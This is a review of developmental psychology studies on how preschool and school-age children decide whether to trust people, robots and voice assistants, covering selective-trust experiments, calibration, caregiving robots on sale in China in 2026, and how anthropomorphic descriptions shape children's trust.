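# How young children calibrate trust in machines, and what caregiving robots should do about it

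## How young children decide whom to believe, and what caregiving robots do today

Young children get much of their knowledge from what other people tell them. A four-year-old cannot check that the Earth is round or that germs exist, so has to take somebody's word for it. Psychologists call anyone who tells a child something an informant. For more than twenty years, they have run experiments on how children, mostly between three and six, choose among informants who disagree. Some informants are now machines. Voice assistants answer children's questions, toys hold conversations with them, and a few companies offer caregiving robots, which keep a child company, teach them or supervise them for a time in place of an adult.

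Do children trust a machine about as much as it deserves? And what should a caregiving robot do when the child's request, the parent's instruction and the child's welfare conflict? Research on the first question began with children's trust in people, and researchers who later studied children's trust in robots used much of the same method.

### The selective-trust experiment

Young children can show selective trust, which means believing some informants more than others because of what they know about them, such as their past accuracy. Psychologists long thought small children were credulous. Sobel and Finiasz (2020), in *How Children Learn From Others*, trace this view to Jean Piaget, who suggested in 1930 that children come to doubt what others tell them only fairly late in development. Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, tested it by introducing three- and four-year-olds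 to two informants, one who named familiar objects correctly and one who named them incorrectly. Both informants then offered names for objects the children did not know. Children who could consistently identify the reliable or the unreliable informant learned the new names from the reliable one, while the other children followed either informant indiscriminately.

*Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007) describes a later version of the procedure. The child watches short films of two women at a table, one in a pink shirt and one in a yellow shirt. In one film, a man puts a brush in front of the women and asks each what it is. One says a brush and the other says a plate. The experimenter pauses the film and asks the child what the object is, which the child almost always knows. After four everyday objects, the experimenter asks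 which woman was not very good at answering.

The film then shows an object that few preschoolers can name, such as a plastic sprinkler attachment. Before either woman speaks, the experimenter asks the child which of them to ask about it (the "ask" question). One woman then calls the object a dax, the other calls it a wug, and the experimenter asks the child what it is called (the "endorse" question). The names are invented, so the child can choose between them only by how accurate each woman was earlier. A child who ignored this would choose the accurate woman half the time, so researchers compare their results with 50%.

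Pasquini and colleagues tested whether children would accept new names from a woman who had been right every time over one who had been wrong every time. Three-year-olds accepted the accurate woman's names 67% of the time and four-year-olds 88%. When the better woman made one mistake in four rounds and the other was still always wrong, four-year-olds sided with the better woman 80% of the time and three-year-olds 50%. Some children protested that both women had been bad at the game. Three-year-olds seem to separate people who have made a mistake from people who haven't, while four-year-olds seem to track roughly how often each person is right. In a second experiment, one woman was right three times in four and the other once in four. Four-year-olds still tended to believe the more accurate woman, although they showed no preference about whom to ask.

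That last ability may be weaker than it seems. Across four studies with 374 children in *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?*, four-year-olds did no better than chance at identifying or believing the more accurate of two informants. Five-year-olds could identify the better one, but children did not believe that informant's answers more often until six, and then only 58% of the time. This matters because a household robot is much more likely to be mostly right and sometimes wrong than to be always wrong.

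Researchers disagree about what goes on in children's heads when they trust one speaker over another. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued that this selective trust may need little beyond attention, because a speaker whose words match what children see holds their interest, and they then learn better from her later words. Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, separated reliability from attention by reversing the order. Forty-two five-year-olds first heard two women each claim that a different odd object was the "Mido". The children learned only afterwards that one woman named things correctly and that the other called a baby a car. They had no reason to pay more attention to the reliable woman when she made her claim, yet 69% later chose her object. More than half of those children gave her reliability as their reason. Many five-year-olds can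 therefore revise an old belief when they find out more about its source, which would help a child who discovers only later that a robot has been giving wrong answers.

Children also don't seem to need much insight into other minds to decide whom to believe. Pasquini and colleagues gave the children in their study a standard test of whether they understood that people can hold false beliefs. The eighteen who failed every question still performed above chance when one of the two women had a perfect record.

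### Competence trust and social trust

Children tend to believe informants who have a good record, but also those who are familiar, older or nicer, or whose answer the majority shares. Their trust can be of two kinds. Competence trust is the belief that an informant knows or can do something, and social trust is the belief that someone is well-meaning, keeps secrets or is a friend. Sobel and Finiasz make nearly the same distinction between "epistemic" and "interpersonal" trust, and note that one can distrust a person and still be willing to learn from them. *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020), in which children played a guessing game with a robot or a person, also treats emotional trust as somewhat independent of objective information.

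Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020), in *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust*, combined 51 studies, containing 88 experiments, in three meta-analyses covering ages three to six. Two of these found that children favoured knowledgeable informants and informants with positive social characteristics, both with medium-to-large effects. The third covered experiments where children had to choose between knowledge and social appeal, for example between a mean informant who is accurate and a kind one who is inaccurate. Three-year-olds showed no preference for the more knowledgeable informant, but children aged four and over preferred that informant.

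Other reviews make that priority look less secure. Sobel and Finiasz reviewed 63 papers on word learning, covering 6,525 children. When the informants differed only in accuracy or expertise, children believed the better one about 67% of the time. This rose to 77% when a social cue also favored that informant and fell to 55% when the cue favored the other. The 55% figure is rough because it comes from only 18 experimental groups. In an earlier review, *Children's Selective Trust* (2019), Tong, Wang and Li measured children's preference for the accurate informant in standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as large. On endorse questions, the median was 0.61 at age three and 0.96 at age four, but in experiments where social traits interfered it was −0.17, a slight preference for the inaccurate informant. Social traits evidently weaken children's preference for accurate informants considerably,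 though older preschoolers still mostly favor accuracy.

Researchers also disagree about what changes at age four. Tong, Wang and Danovitch found that four-year-olds were more likely than three-year-olds to believe the knowledgeable informant. Sobel and Finiasz included children under three and treated age as a continuous scale. They found that children improved with age on questions about whom to ask and who was good at naming, but not on endorse questions, which test whose answer a child accepts. They interpret this to mean that young children use good information early and learn later to seek out good sources.

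Children learn to separate the two kinds of trust later still. In *Epistemic or interpersonal?*, 134 children aged five to seven compared informants with different strengths, such as one who was smart but mean. Some tasks called for knowledge and others for somebody to share with. Seven-year-olds changed their choice to suit the task, while five-year-olds discounted an informant's knowledge if the informant was mean. A robot maker could exploit the same habit in reverse, since a soft coat and a friendly voice may win a robot social trust unrelated to the quality of its answers.

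### The early readiness to believe

Children can easily doubt an informant in an experiment with two, because they can believe the other one instead. Three-year-olds can look far more gullible when only one adult is present.

Jaswal, Croft and colleagues (2010), in *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, played a hiding game with three-year-olds. An adult hid a sticker under one of two coloured cups. She told some children it was under the other cup. For the rest, she put an arrow on the empty cup without saying where the sticker was. In each of eight rounds, the child could look under one cup and keep the sticker if it was there. All the children chose the wrong cup at first. Those who saw the arrow soon learned to search under the opposite cup, while those who heard the false statement kept choosing the wrong one. HealthDay's *Young Kids Easily Trust What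 They're Told* reports that nine of the 16 children who heard the false statement never found the sticker. Jaswal's explanation is that believing what people say works as a shortcut. Parents and caregivers mostly tell children things they think are true, so a child who believes them saves a lot of effort and seldom loses by it.

Young children may even believe what an adult tells them over what they saw themselves. In *Dealing with conflicting information* (2010), children watched an adult hide a toy in one place and then heard the adult say it was somewhere else. Most three-year-olds looked where the adult said it was, while four- and five-year-olds looked where they had seen it hidden.

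*The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* offers another explanation for the contrast with the arrow. A child misled by an arrow may stop trusting the adult, or may keep trusting her and conclude that in this game an arrow marks the empty cup. Plain words are harder to reinterpret in this way. If this is right, the children in the arrow group were not especially sceptical, and the experiment is weaker evidence that children find speech especially hard to doubt. Even so, nine children lost a sticker eight times in a row because an adult told them where to look.

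Sobel and Finiasz found that in word-learning experiments children under four did better, if anything, when they had met a single informant than when they had met several. The number of informants therefore cannot fully explain the bias. Learning a new word may require a different kind of doubt than finding a hidden sticker.

In *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025) tested whether children at a Chinese kindergarten would leave with a stranger. While a child played alone, a woman came in, named the child's mother and father, and invited the child out to a car to fetch a gift. For some children, she got the parents' names wrong. Among three- and four-year-olds, 69% went with her when the names were right and 57% when they were wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Among five- and six-year-olds, 47% went when the names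 were right and only one child went when they were wrong. When the stranger was a man, 11 of 15 younger children left with him after hearing the wrong names. Each group had about fifteen children, so the percentages are rough, and a small child may follow an adult out of obedience rather than belief. Even so, the wrong names gave the younger children a reason to doubt the stranger, and most of them still went.

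Older findings of early scepticism may also partly reflect how researchers asked the question. In *The quest for truth*, St. Pierre and colleagues (2025) did not make children choose between two answers, and almost all the children at first accepted a surprising claim. Whether the speaker had a local or a foreign accent affected how the children later tested the claim and whether they still believed it afterwards. A child's initial agreement may therefore be a poor measure of what the child ends up believing.

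### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the informant is on the topic at hand. Overtrust means relying on an informant more than its reliability warrants, and undertrust means relying on it less.

Suppose a child accepts nine in ten of a home robot's statements, whatever the subject. The robot is right nine times in ten about animals but only five times in ten about medicines. Her trust is calibrated on animals, because her rate of acceptance equals the robot's rate of accuracy. She overtrusts the robot on medicines, where her acceptance rate exceeds its accuracy by four in ten. If she accepted only half of what it told her about animals, she would be undertrusting it and would reject many true statements.

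If the robot makes 100 statements on each subject and the child cannot tell the true ones from the false, she will believe about nine falsehoods about animals and about 45 about medicines. Calibration adjusts only her overall level of belief. A calibrated child can still believe the one false statement in ten, and would need some knowledge of her own to catch it.

Most selective-trust experiments do not measure calibration. They show whether a child prefers an accurate informant to an inaccurate one, but not how much she would believe the inaccurate one if nobody else were there. Jaswal's hiding game comes closer, since the child has to act on one adult's claim or reject it. The adult's words were wrong every time, so calibrated trust in them would have been close to zero, but most of the three-year-olds trusted them far more than that.

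Young children have some of the skills needed to calibrate trust by subject. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe experiments in which children from the age of three met one person who was good at naming toys and another who was good at fixing them. The children went to the first for names and the second for repairs. The invented robot poses a harder problem because a single informant, with a single voice, is strong on some subjects and weak on others. Hermes and colleagues also note that young children expect nice people to be smart and knowledgeable people to be nice, which would push a child towards one general impression of the robot. *Living in a digital ecology* reports somewhat encouraging evidence that three- and four-year-olds adjusted their trust in robots and voice assistants to past accuracy, while trusting people more or less regardless of it.

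### Caregiving robots in late 2026

How much this matters in practice depends on what the robots do with children, which for now is mostly keeping them company and teaching them. Reports from two Chinese trade fairs in the summer of 2026 give prices and an idea of the scale.

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, the start-up Weilai Buyuan advertised a robot for rent at 3,000 yuan a month. Its co-founder Shen Luyi told Hu Shujuan (2026), in *机器人进家* ("Robots enter the home"), that more than 500 households were paying to use its robots, and gave the same figure a month later. This is the company's own count, and it is small for a country of China's size. The robots can put away toys and clothes, but Shen said their main work was keeping children company and monitoring the safety of old people who live alone. Pan Yujie and Zhao Xu (2026), in *机器人，离服务“一老一小”还有多远*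 ("How far are robots from serving the old and the young?"), report that the robots offer children coding lessons, English practice, chess and hide-and-seek. The same machine therefore draws on a child's competence trust in chess and English, and on social trust in hide-and-seek.

Other companies are taking a similar approach with smaller robots. Bumi, which is less than a metre tall and sells well online in China, is aimed at education and companionship. The Qiyuan Q1 is 88 centimetres tall and weighs 15 kilograms. It was expected to reach buyers soon after mid-September, according to China Daily's *Robotics companies eye homes as potential market* (2026). Tian Hua, who runs the Q1's parent company, said that small robots are safer and more approachable, and that many parents worry about their children's education and attachment to phones.

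Robots still struggle with physical care. Hu watched robots at the Shanghai fair fetch an apple, open a bottle and load a bowl into a dishwasher, often slowly, and some responded late to spoken commands because the hall was noisy. Staff from Fourier and Spirit AI, two of the companies showing housework, said that these were demonstrations and that they had no plans yet to put robots in homes. Homes are difficult for robots because chairs get moved, toys are left on the floor and pets wander through, and an error that would spoil a part in a factory could injure somebody. In Beijing, one exhibitor showed a wheelchair that converts into a service robot and helps with feeding, but developers told Pan and Zhao that current robots cannot look after disabled old people and are used mainly for remote monitoring and reminders. Washing and dressing a toddler would probably be no easier for them.

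Price is a further obstacle. Babu, a plush-looking companion robot that greets people unprompted when they come home, costs about 10,000 yuan. Zhao Wenxuan, a product specialist at the company behind it, admitted that some customers wonder why they should buy a robot when a smart speaker with a screen does much the same job for a few hundred yuan. He answered that the experience is different. He also thought the soft-toy look makes small children more willing to befriend it.

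## Experiments in which a robot or a person names things wrongly

A child who befriends a soft-looking robot won't necessarily believe what it says. To find out when children do believe robots, psychologists have used robots in the selective-trust experiment. The robot is usually a Nao, a humanoid 58 centimetres tall that can walk, speak and gesture. Some teams test the robot alone, and others compare it with a person. Their results seem contradictory at first, with small children trusting robots less than people in one experiment, equally in another and more in a third.

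### One informant at a time

Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, tested 120 Singaporean children aged three to five. Each child watched either a Nao robot or a woman name familiar objects, correctly for some children and incorrectly for others. The same informant then offered names for new objects. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, the woman copied the robot's movements to keep the comparison fair. A separate experimenter sat beside the child and asked the questions, so the child would not feel pressured to agree with the informant.

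Children of all ages trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate woman. When the informant was inaccurate, children above the median age of about four years and seven months distrusted the robot and the woman alike, while younger children accepted more from the woman than from the robot.

The younger children's doubts about the robot were the better calibrated response, because an informant who calls a ball a book is a poor source of names. Their mistake was trusting the woman too much, although the pattern can look like a prejudice against machines. Asia Research News suggests that younger children may rely more on who an informant is, and older children more on what the informant knows.

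The result for younger children comes from a small sample. If the 120 children were divided equally among the four groups, each group had 30 children, only about 15 of them in the younger half. The sessions also took place in 2017 and 2018, well before chatbots became common. Li and Yow's earlier conference abstract, *Do children really have a trust bias?*, also describes 120 children. It reports that preschoolers in general treated the inaccurate robot more harshly, while the journal article limits this finding to the younger half.

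The Chinese experiment in *Living in a digital ecology* supports the same conclusion. Preschoolers judged machines, but not people, by their past accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned 180 children to a robot, a voice assistant or a person that was either accurate or inaccurate, with about 30 children in each of the six groups. The children were just over four on average, which would put most of them in the younger half of the Singaporean sample, so the two experiments agree rather well.

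Children aged four to seven, at least, seem as ready to believe an unfamiliar robot as an unfamiliar person. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) asked 168 American children of this age to pick an odd object's name from three choices, after a Nao robot or a woman had suggested one. In the first round, before the children knew how accurate their partner was, 62% followed the robot and 61% followed the woman, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. In Singapore, too, children trusted the robot less than the woman only when the informant had made errors.

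### A robot against a person

In *People Do Not Always Know Best*, Baumann, Goldman and colleagues (2023) had Canadian three- and five-year-olds choose between a robot and a person. Over Zoom, the children watched a video of a Nao robot sitting beside a young woman. The robot named everyday objects correctly, while the woman called a car a book, a ball a shoe and a cup a dog. The two then gave different invented names to things few children can name, such as the top of a turkey baster or a silicone muffin container. The five-year-olds were much more likely to use the robot's word than the woman's, but the three-year-olds showed no preference.

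The researchers repeated the experiment with new children and with Cozmo, a small robot shaped like a truck, and got similar results. According to Concordia University's *Preschoolers prefer to learn from a competent robot than an incompetent human*, they also asked the children whether organs or gears belonged inside a robot. Three-year-olds chose both, but five-year-olds mostly chose gears, so the older children trusted the robot over a woman even though they knew it was a machine.

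The three-year-olds may have ignored the robot's record, or they may have used it but had an equally strong preference for learning from a person. Baumann and colleagues always made the robot right and the woman wrong, so their data can't separate these explanations. *What makes a good robot teacher?* (Young, 2020) describes an earlier experiment by Kimberly Brink and Henry Wellman, in which 60 three-year-olds watched one Nao robot name familiar objects correctly and another get every name wrong. The children preferred to learn from the accurate robot. Since three-year-olds can use a robot's record when the alternative is another robot, a preference for people seems the likelier explanation for the result in Baumann's experiment.

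Brink and Wellman also tested 47 other three-year-olds with two faceless machines that looked a bit like plastic sea urchins, and the result was different. A hand pulled a string to start each machine's voice, which was the same robotic voice as before. The children noticed which machine had been right but did not consistently trust it. The Chinese children did adjust their trust in a voice assistant to its accuracy, although it had no face either. These children were a little older, may have recognised the kind of device, and had no second machine to choose instead.

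Experiments without speech make it less likely that three-year-olds simply doubt that a robot is a good source of words. In *Do preschoolers trust a competent robot pointer?* (2024), a robot pointed at a toy inside a transparent box while a person pointed at an empty box. Both then pointed at boxes that the children could not see into. Three-year-olds asked the robot for help more often than they asked the person. At a conference in Barcelona in May 2026, Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann presented *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, which covers two studies of informants that do not speak. Three-year-olds were sensitive to accuracy but hesitated to side with a competent robot over an incompetent person, so some of them seem to know which informant is better and still not follow it. Five-year-olds sided with the accurate robots, even though these robots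 gave few signs of acting for themselves.

Stower, Kappas and Sommer tested 111 children aged three to six and added a case that Baumann and colleagues had left out, in which neither informant makes a mistake. *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* (Dolan, 2024) describes the procedure, in which parents guided their children through an online survey with videos of a robot and a human. For some children both were reliable, for others only the robot, and for the rest only the human. Children mostly sided with whichever had been right, and they leaned towards the robot when both had been.

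This preference for the robot is not overtrust, because two informants with perfect records deserve equal belief and a child loses nothing by picking either. It probably has more to do with liking, since children also tended to choose the robot as a friend, a teacher and someone to tell a secret to.

The same children tended to say that an unreliable human did things on purpose, but did not say this of an unreliable robot. *What Thats Not a Chair!*, about an experiment on robot errors with three- to five-year-olds, reports that children use their understanding of people to make sense of robots. If so, they don't apply all of it to robots. They may see a robot's error more as a fault than a trick, which would help explain Stower and colleagues' finding that errors did not necessarily put children off the robot as a companion.

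### Asking a machine and believing it

Children may want to ask a machine a question without being especially inclined to believe its answer. In *Children prefer to learn from smart devices, but do not trust them more than humans*, Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues introduced 30 children aged five and six in New York State to an Amazon Echo, a smart speaker, and to a person called Sami. An experimenter then showed them pictures of three obscure animals: a tarsier, a thorny dragon and an okapi. For each animal, the child chose which of the two to ask where it came from, heard both answers, and said where they thought it came from. The Echo answered correctly, while Sami wrongly placed tarsiers in Alaska and Antarctica, and okapis in Japan, China and Indonesia.

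The children clearly preferred to ask the Echo, but showed no reliable preference when deciding whose answer to believe. Wojcik and colleagues' statistical model implies that a typical child asked the Echo about 70% of the time and believed it about 60% of the time. With 30 children and three animals, 60% is too close to an even split to establish a preference. It is also poor evidence that the children doubted the Echo, since if anything they believed it slightly more often than not.

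Wojcik and colleagues suggest that children asked the Echo because it was new and fun. They also suggest that children may have felt obliged to side with Sami, who was in the room and whose feelings could be hurt. If so, the experiment would have understated how much the children believed the Echo.

In the Echo experiment, children always heard a second answer after the first, which gave them a reason to hesitate. A child alone with a smart speaker at home usually hears only one. Young children readily believe a single informant, so a preference for asking the machine could easily turn into a habit of believing it.

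### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict disappears if we use the experiments with a single informant to predict how children choose between two. The older children in Singapore believed an accurate robot and doubted an inaccurate woman, so they should pick the robot when the two disagree, as the Canadian five-year-olds did. The younger children also believed the accurate robot, but they were more willing to believe the inaccurate woman than the inaccurate robot. They might well waver between the accurate robot and the inaccurate woman, as the Canadian three-year-olds did. Children with much the same beliefs could therefore fit both the headline that children would rather learn from robots than from people and the headline that they forgive people more than robots.

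The robot's advantage when both informants had been right is harder to predict from the Singaporean results, which would suggest an even split. But a forced choice can make a small difference look large. Suppose a child is 90% sure that the robot is right and 88% sure that the person is. She would accept both answers if she were tested with one informant at a time, but she might pick the robot every time if she had to choose.

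The effect of age differs between experiments. Dolan reports that the younger children in Stower's experiment leaned towards the robot and that older children increasingly preferred the human, especially when the human had been reliable. This may be partly because older children pay more attention to accuracy. Di Dio and colleagues tested 94 Italian children aged three to nine face to face and found roughly the reverse, with three-year-olds tending to trust the person more and seven-year-olds the robot. In their game, a Nao or a person guessed which of two boxes hid a doll, and then the child guessed. The researchers had the partner guess correctly until the child had followed it three times in a row, then incorrectly until the child had gone against it three times in a row, and then correctly again. If the child hadn't done this within ten rounds, the game moved on anyway.

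Those differences appeared only after Di Dio and colleagues adjusted for whether children understood that people can hold false beliefs. For the three-year-olds, the difference was about one and a half times its standard error, which is weak evidence. The game was also unusual because neither partner could see where the doll was, so a child who followed the robot was relying on its luck. Children who understood false beliefs were less inclined to follow either partner, perhaps because they realised that both were only guessing.

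Nearly every experiment measures trust differently, by whether children accept a new word, whom they choose to ask, or whether they copy a guess. A child could score high on one measure and low on another without changing their mind about robots.

Country may matter too, but the experiments in different countries also used different methods. Researchers in Singapore and China tested one informant at a time, while those in Canada tested a robot against a person. The American word game allows a partial comparison with the Asian experiments because each child had only one partner. In that game, children's trust after errors did not differ overall between the robot and the woman. But these children were four to seven, and a bell or a buzzer told them after each round who had been right, so country was not the only difference. Researchers would have to run the same procedure in several countries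 to find out whether country matters.

### From naming objects to living with a robot

In naming experiments, children can tell when the informant is wrong, because a four-year-old already knows that a ball is not a book. At home, children mostly can't check a robot's answers this way, because they ask about things they don't know, such as why it rains.

Errors at home would also be rarer and more scattered than in these experiments. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants, Teachers, and Peers?*, cite research in which preschoolers asked more than 76 information-seeking questions an hour. A child who questioned a home robot at a tenth of that rate for one hour a day would hear nearly 700 answers in 90 days. If the robot were right 95% of the time, about 34 of those answers would be false, mixed in with the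 true ones. These errors would be much harder to notice than those of an informant who gets every common object wrong.

Flanagan's game comes a little closer to this, because the partner's accuracy changed over time. It suggested the right name in the first four rounds and the wrong one in the last four. After one error, between 57% and 68% of the children in each group still followed it. After two, between 25% and 43% did in five of the six groups, about what guessing would produce. The partner had still been right in four rounds out of six, which is better than guessing among three names, but the children seem to have given more weight to the latest rounds. In this game they were right to do so, because the partner's remaining suggestions were all wrong. With a home robot that makes occasional random errors, the same habit would lead children to undertrust it after two errors close together.

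The partner's reaction to its errors also affected children's trust. Some partners admitted the mistake, some admitted it and apologised, and some gloated about having given the child the wrong answer. In the sixth group, where a woman gloated, only two of 28 children followed her after her second error. Older children lost trust sooner than younger ones in a robot that admitted its mistakes without apologising, but they trusted an apologising robot more than an apologising woman. The finding about apologies came from an analysis that was not planned in advance, and the estimate is imprecise. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that older children hear a person's apology as good manners and a robot's as sincere. If the result is right, it is worrying, because the robot's next suggestion was also wrong after every apology, and a manufacturer can program an apology far more easily than it can make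 the robot's answers more accurate.

Haber and colleagues used scientific explanations instead of names in a study of 310 American children aged four to six. Each child first picked the voice assistant they knew most about from Alexa, Siri and Google Home. An experimenter then asked questions such as how fish breathe underwater and why it rains, and read out two explanations, one supposedly from the assistant and the other from a child or a teacher. One explanation gave a mechanism (fish take in water through their gills) and the other was circular (fish breathe under the water and do not live on land). The experimenter attributed the explanations with a mechanism to the assistant for half of the children and to the other informant for the other half.

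Children preferred to ask the assistant and preferred its explanations, whether the alternative was another child or a teacher. When the alternative was a child, the quality of the assistant's explanations made no detectable difference. When it was a teacher, the quality of both the assistant's and the teacher's explanations made a difference across the five questions taken together, and six-year-olds leaned towards the teacher more than four-year-olds did. Haber and colleagues conclude that children seem to ignore the quality of a voice assistant's explanations, which fits their first experiment better than their second. Children in both experiments tended to rate the assistant as good at explaining even when it had given only circular explanations. They were evenly divided about a teacher who did the same.

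That looks like overtrust, but the comparison favoured the assistant because children had chosen it as the device they knew best, while the teacher was a stranger in a picture. The experimenter also asked whose explanation the child liked, which may not be the one the child would rely on.

When the question is about health, children may prefer to ask people rather than machines. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14, mostly older than those in the other experiments, whom they would rather ask about their own health. The children chose a doctor over a chatbot 98% of the time, but an ordinary grown-up over a chatbot only 60% of the time. The second comparison is closer to life at home, where a doctor is seldom present. The children only said whom they would ask, and did not have to act on advice that might be wrong.

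The closest evidence on safety comes from the Chinese kindergarten where wrong information made older children, but not younger ones, less willing to leave with a stranger. Older children in Singapore likewise doubted an inaccurate woman more than younger ones did. This similarity suggests that naming tasks reveal something about riskier decisions. But many of the children at the kindergarten could also rely on a rule against leaving with strangers. In Mou and colleagues' experiment with a male stranger, all 34 children who refused to leave had learned the rule, compared with only six of the 23 who left. Age probably explains part of this difference, because most of those who refused were in the older group. A rule about strangers also gives a child little help in deciding whether to obey a familiar robot that tells her to open the front door.

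Children may follow a caregiving robot's gestures over its words. *Children's reliance on the non-verbal cues of a robot versus a human* describes an experiment in which a speaker's pointing conflicted with the name it gave. Children tended to follow the pointing, at least as often with a person as with a robot. A robot that warned a child about one cup while gesturing at another could therefore mislead her even if its words were correct.

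A robot's accuracy in naming objects is probably least informative about how well it handles feelings. There may be several reasonable ways to make up with a friend, and knowing the correct name for a ball is little evidence that a robot would suggest one of them. Some researchers now test factual and social questions separately. *The Minds That Matter* describes an experiment with one condition about facts and another about social choices, such as how many cookies to give.

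None of these experiments followed children through months with a robot. Dolan warns that children's high initial interest may have favoured the robot in Stower's study, and that only longer studies could show whether their trust lasts. Single-session attempts to measure familiarity have been crude. Wojcik and colleagues asked parents how many minutes their child had spent on an interactive device the day before, and the most common answer was none. Time on a device did not predict whom the children asked or believed. Haber and colleagues cite a study in which 18 families with five- and six-year-olds received smart speakers. About 24% of the children's questions concerned science and technology, 18% practical matters such as the weather, and 9% personal information. These percentages indicate what children want to know from a machine at home, but they don't measure how often children believe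 the answers.

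## Robots described as having a mind, feelings or a body

In the naming experiments, children knew little about a robot except whether it had been right. At home, they may also hear from a parent, an advertisement or the robot itself that it remembers their birthday or gets lonely. Such descriptions encourage children to anthropomorphize the robot, which means attributing human qualities such as thoughts, feelings or intentions to it. If anthropomorphism makes children trust a robot more, a manufacturer could gain their trust by describing the robot as more human, without making it more accurate.

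### One robot, four descriptions

In *The Minds That Matter* (2025), Anastasiia Crean and Arber Tasimi, psychologists at Emory University, showed 287 American children aged six to nine pictures of Nao robots that differed only in colour, and gave each robot its own description. The thinking robot could figure things out, remember, make choices and talk. The feeling robot could be happy or sad, feel love and tell nice from mean. The bodily robot could get hungry, tired or sick and could feel pain. The plain robot could do none of these things.

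In the first of three studies, 95 children rated all four robots from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot"). They said how similar each robot was to children like them, how much they wanted to be its friend, how nice it was and how much they would like to learn from it. The descriptions of the first three robots didn't spell out what each one lacked, so a child could easily have assumed that the feeling robot could think too. Crean and Tasimi therefore ran the study again with 96 other children. This time they also told the children what each robot could not do, checked that they had understood, and asked how smart each robot was. These are the average ratings from the second study:

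| Robot | Similar to me | Want as a friend | Nice | Want to learn from | Smart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1.32 | 2.03 | 1.94 | 2.02 | 2.28 |
| Feeling | 1.46 | 1.98 | 2.45 | 1.62 | 1.51 |
| Bodily | 1.40 | 1.75 | 2.02 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| Plain | 0.52 | 1.27 | 1.56 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

Each kind of ability raised children's ratings of the robot on every measure. Compared with the plain robot, the other three scored 0.83 to 0.95 standard deviations higher on similarity, 0.47 to 0.70 on friendship, 0.36 to 0.81 on niceness and 0.53 to 0.86 on the wish to learn. Children found a robot that gets hungry about as similar to themselves as one that thinks. The gains in similarity were larger in the first study, around 1.4 standard deviations, perhaps because nobody had told those children what the robots lacked.

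The three abilities affected the other ratings differently. Children found the feeling robot nicer than the thinking robot by 0.45 standard deviations and nicer than the bodily robot by 0.43. They preferred to learn from the thinking robot, by 0.33 over the feeling robot and 0.42 over the bodily robot, and rated it smarter than those two by 0.61 and 0.78 respectively. They rated the thinking robot as highly as the feeling robot for friendship. In the first study, children also found the feeling robot the nicest, but they were about as keen to learn from it as from the thinking robot.

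The children may have called the feeling robot nice partly because its description contained the word. Crean and Tasimi found that the rating did not depend on how soon the question followed the description, which is somewhat reassuring.

In the second study, the experimenter told children that the feeling robot, the bodily robot and the plain robot could not understand things with their minds. Children still rated the feeling robot's smartness at 1.51 and the bodily robot's at 1.34, against 0.79 for the plain robot. Hunger and sadness are poor evidence of intelligence, so these children seem to have treated one human quality as a sign of others. The plain robot's description may have exaggerated the gap, since it began with the statement that the robot could not do anything the child could do.

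By nine and a half, children no longer reliably rated the feeling or bodily robot as smarter than the plain one. Other distinctions appeared around seven or eight. From seven, children rated the thinking robot smarter than the feeling robot, and the feeling robot nicer than the thinking robot. These distinctions appeared mainly because older children gave lower ratings to the robots that lacked the relevant ability, while their ratings of the best robot stayed about the same.

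Crean and Tasimi estimated these ages from a trend across all the children, so a weaker difference could exist at younger ages without being detected. But the youngest children in the study drew the fewest distinctions. The study did not include four- or five-year-olds, and there is little reason to expect them to draw sharper ones. A preschooler may treat almost any human-sounding ability as a sign that a robot is both nice and clever.

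### Whose word and whose example

In the third study, half of the 96 children chose between the names that the thinking robot and the feeling robot gave to unfamiliar objects. From the age of seven and a half, children chose the thinking robot's name more often than chance, at an estimated rate of at least 63%. Younger children showed no reliable preference.

The other half heard that the robots had given stickers, toys or cookies to a box for children who had none. Each child then chose which robot's example to follow. Children of all ages split about evenly between the thinking robot and the feeling robot, even though the feeling robot could supposedly tell nice from mean. This doesn't show that they considered the two robots equally good guides to sharing. The experimenter never said how much either robot had given, so the children were agreeing to copy an unknown number, and children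 with no basis for choosing would be expected to split about evenly.

Children aged eight and a half and over also preferred the thinking robot to the bodily one across both tasks. They had no preference between the feeling robot and the bodily robot in either task. Being seen as nice therefore did not make the feeling robot more believable to them than a robot described only as able to feel hunger, tiredness, pain and sickness.

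The third study used the looser descriptions from the first and did not check whether children had understood them, which may have made some differences harder to detect. The robots also had no record of right or wrong answers. The older children believed the thinking robot because somebody had told them it could think, and Crean and Tasimi did not test whether they would still believe it after it made an obvious mistake, such as calling a ball a book.

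### Human-likeness and trust

Crean and Tasimi changed only a few sentences, but real robots also differ in shape, movement and manner. Shape may matter less than expected, since Canadian five-year-olds sided with an accurate truck-shaped robot much as they did with an accurate humanoid. In the widest survey of robot behaviour, *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (2021), Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues combined 20 studies in which children aged 3 to 17 interacted with a robot directly instead of watching a video. In each comparison, they labelled one condition more human-like and the other more robot-like, then calculated which one children trusted more.

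Stower and colleagues found tentative evidence that human-like features lowered competence trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation (−0.26), but only when they analysed competence trust and social trust together. When they analysed competence trust by itself, the estimate was slightly positive (0.17) and compatible with no effect. The studies were also very small. A typical one had about an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, and a reliable experiment would need around 500 children in each group.

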